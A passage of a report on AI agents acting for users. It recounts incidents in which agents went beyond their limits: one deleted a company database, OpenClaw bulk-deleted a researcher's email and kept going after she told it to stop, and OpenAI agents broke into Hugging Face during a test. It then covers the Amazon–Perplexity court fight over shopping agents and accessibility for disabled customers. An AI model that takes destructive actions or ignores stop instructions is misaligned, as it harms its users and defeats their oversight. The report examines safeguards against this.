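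The next morning was a Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. The recovery did not restore the lost working time, much of which fell on small businesses that had no say in what the agent could do.

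Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, however the deletion is requested. Such a delay works even when an agent breaks its rules and its token grants too much access. The one-day wait suggested for Rosa's large payments would protect her in the same way, provided somebody checked the payments during that day.

### A Meta researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

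Yue told the agent to stop from her phone, but it continued. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that shows her messages in between the agent's commands. One command was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut the agent down. Axios later wrote that the agent had deleted files from her Mac, but Yue's own posts describe emails.

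According to Yue, the inbox was too large for the model's working text, so the agent compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version that left out her instruction. If so, the agent did not ignore the original limit, because its working text no longer included it. Yue wasn't certain of the whole cause, because she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, which is a clearer example of ignoring a limit.

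The agent could delete Yue's email, though it only needed to read it to make suggestions. Read-only access, which Muse offers, would have stayed in force after compaction. After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule. That might keep the rule from disappearing again, but the model would still have to follow it.

Yue bore the loss herself, and it may have been small, since people can usually recover email from the trash for some time. A family could find it harder to stop an agent. If Rosa's agent ran on a computer in her house, Ana couldn't get to it quickly from work. She would need a way to withdraw the agent's access at the email service, from any phone and without relying on the agent to read a message.

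Yue's trial also shows the limits of testing an agent on a small scale. Ana might watch an agent handle one bill correctly for a month and then connect it to an account with twenty years of email. She would have learned little from that month about how the agent behaves once its working text is full.

### What can be learned from a few cases

The PocketOS and OpenClaw agents were doing ordinary jobs when they went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. This is evidence that capable agents may act against the limits set for them.

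Case reports show what can happen but can't establish how often it does. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026), while hardly anybody would have read about an agent that sorted an inbox correctly. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents had similar access and caused no harm. One credible case is still enough reason to take an easy precaution, such as read-only access for an agent that only makes suggestions.

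Neither agent was acting for a child or a dependent adult, and the children in the Apple case had no AI agent. Crane and Yue also work in technology and noticed the damage within minutes. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. If an agent started deleting Rosa's email, the deletions might go unnoticed until a bill went unpaid.

### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

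Amazon wants to refuse requests from outside companies' agents even when its customers intend them, whereas Railway carried out a request that its customer never intended. Amazon's main court case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user.

Comet runs on the customer's own computer and uses her Amazon account. The assistant takes screenshots of the pages Comet displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant therefore has the customer's permission to shop, but Amazon intends to let outside agents do so only with its agreement.

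Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Search Engine Land reports. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that had gathered its users' data, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

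On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It reasoned that the federal law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's, so the person accessing Amazon was the customer. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

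Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected its bid, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. That left the August ruling in place, but the ruling is narrow and still leaves a shop several ways to refuse an agent:

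| What the shop does | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Blocks the agent with software | The ruling does not forbid it |
| Bans agents in its terms of service | The court said that Amazon can still regulate access this way |
| Sues the agent's developer under the hacking laws | Unlikely to succeed if the agent works as Comet does |
| Sues the developer on other grounds | Undecided |

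So a shop may, for now, refuse an agent that its customer authorised, but it can't count on hacking law to enforce the refusal. Amazon has changed its approach accordingly. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood how Comet works, the court's August reasoning may no longer apply.

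Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet because its browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta's computers therefore connect to the shop, so it is harder to argue that only the customer has access. No court has yet ruled on this difference. It could matter to families because an agent that works while its user is asleep will often run in a data centre.

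### The arguments for and against refusal

Amazon argues that companies offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says have the same obligations to restaurants. Amazon complains that the agent Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta replies that Muse never sees the passwords.

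Perplexity compares its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It argues that if Amazon wins, any platform could block outside agents regardless of what its users want. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which earned about $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Agents don't look at advertisements, so Amazon has a financial reason to block them. Its security concerns may still be valid, but this financial interest is a reason to ask whether a narrower rule would address them.

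The request that agents identify themselves seems reasonable. A supermarket that could recognise Rosa's agent could refuse to sell it gift cards while still selling them to Rosa. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives its developer a reason to hide it. Shops would probably get more cooperation if they promised to accept agents that identified themselves and met published conditions.

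The August ruling may also leave the customer with the risk, because if she is the one accessing the site, she may be the one breaking its terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. Rosa could then be responsible for breaking terms she had never read, through an agent Ana had set up. She is more likely to lose her account, the penalty Resy has announced, than to be sued.

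### What a refusal means for a disabled customer

When an agent is blocked, many shoppers only spend a few extra minutes on a website, but a blind customer may find the site much harder to use. TetraLogical's *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025) describes Innosearch, an AI shopping service that presents products from 500,000 online stores in one consistent format. In the article's example, Innosearch identified a jumper as men's, which wasn't obvious to a screen-reader user on the retailer's own page.

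In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) examine how people with visual impairments might shop by talking to an agent that can read the screen and operate the site for them. If a shop refuses such an agent, the customer may have to ask a relative to place the order. The relative would then know about and have a say in purchases the customer could have made alone.

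A blind user may be unable to check what an agent has put in the basket if the agent shows its work only on a screen. She needs to hear the item, price and delivery address before she approves the purchase.

Before the August ruling, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's legal theory could reach far beyond AI agents. It listed screen readers, pop-up blockers and tools that change text spacing, which also process pages automatically for logged-in users. The ACLU had filed a brief opposing Amazon's position, so its list shows how far the theory might stretch, not what Amazon had threatened to do. The Ninth Circuit's ruling reduces that risk under the hacking laws, but it does not decide whether a shop that bans agents must make an exception for a customer who needs an agent because of a disability.

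A shop could make such an exception without accepting every agent. It might let a customer register one agent on her account, as it might accept a named carer who places her orders. It could still limit how fast the agent sends requests and suspend it if it caused problems. But to register Rosa's agent, somebody would have to tell the supermarket that she needs help, and she may prefer to keep that private.
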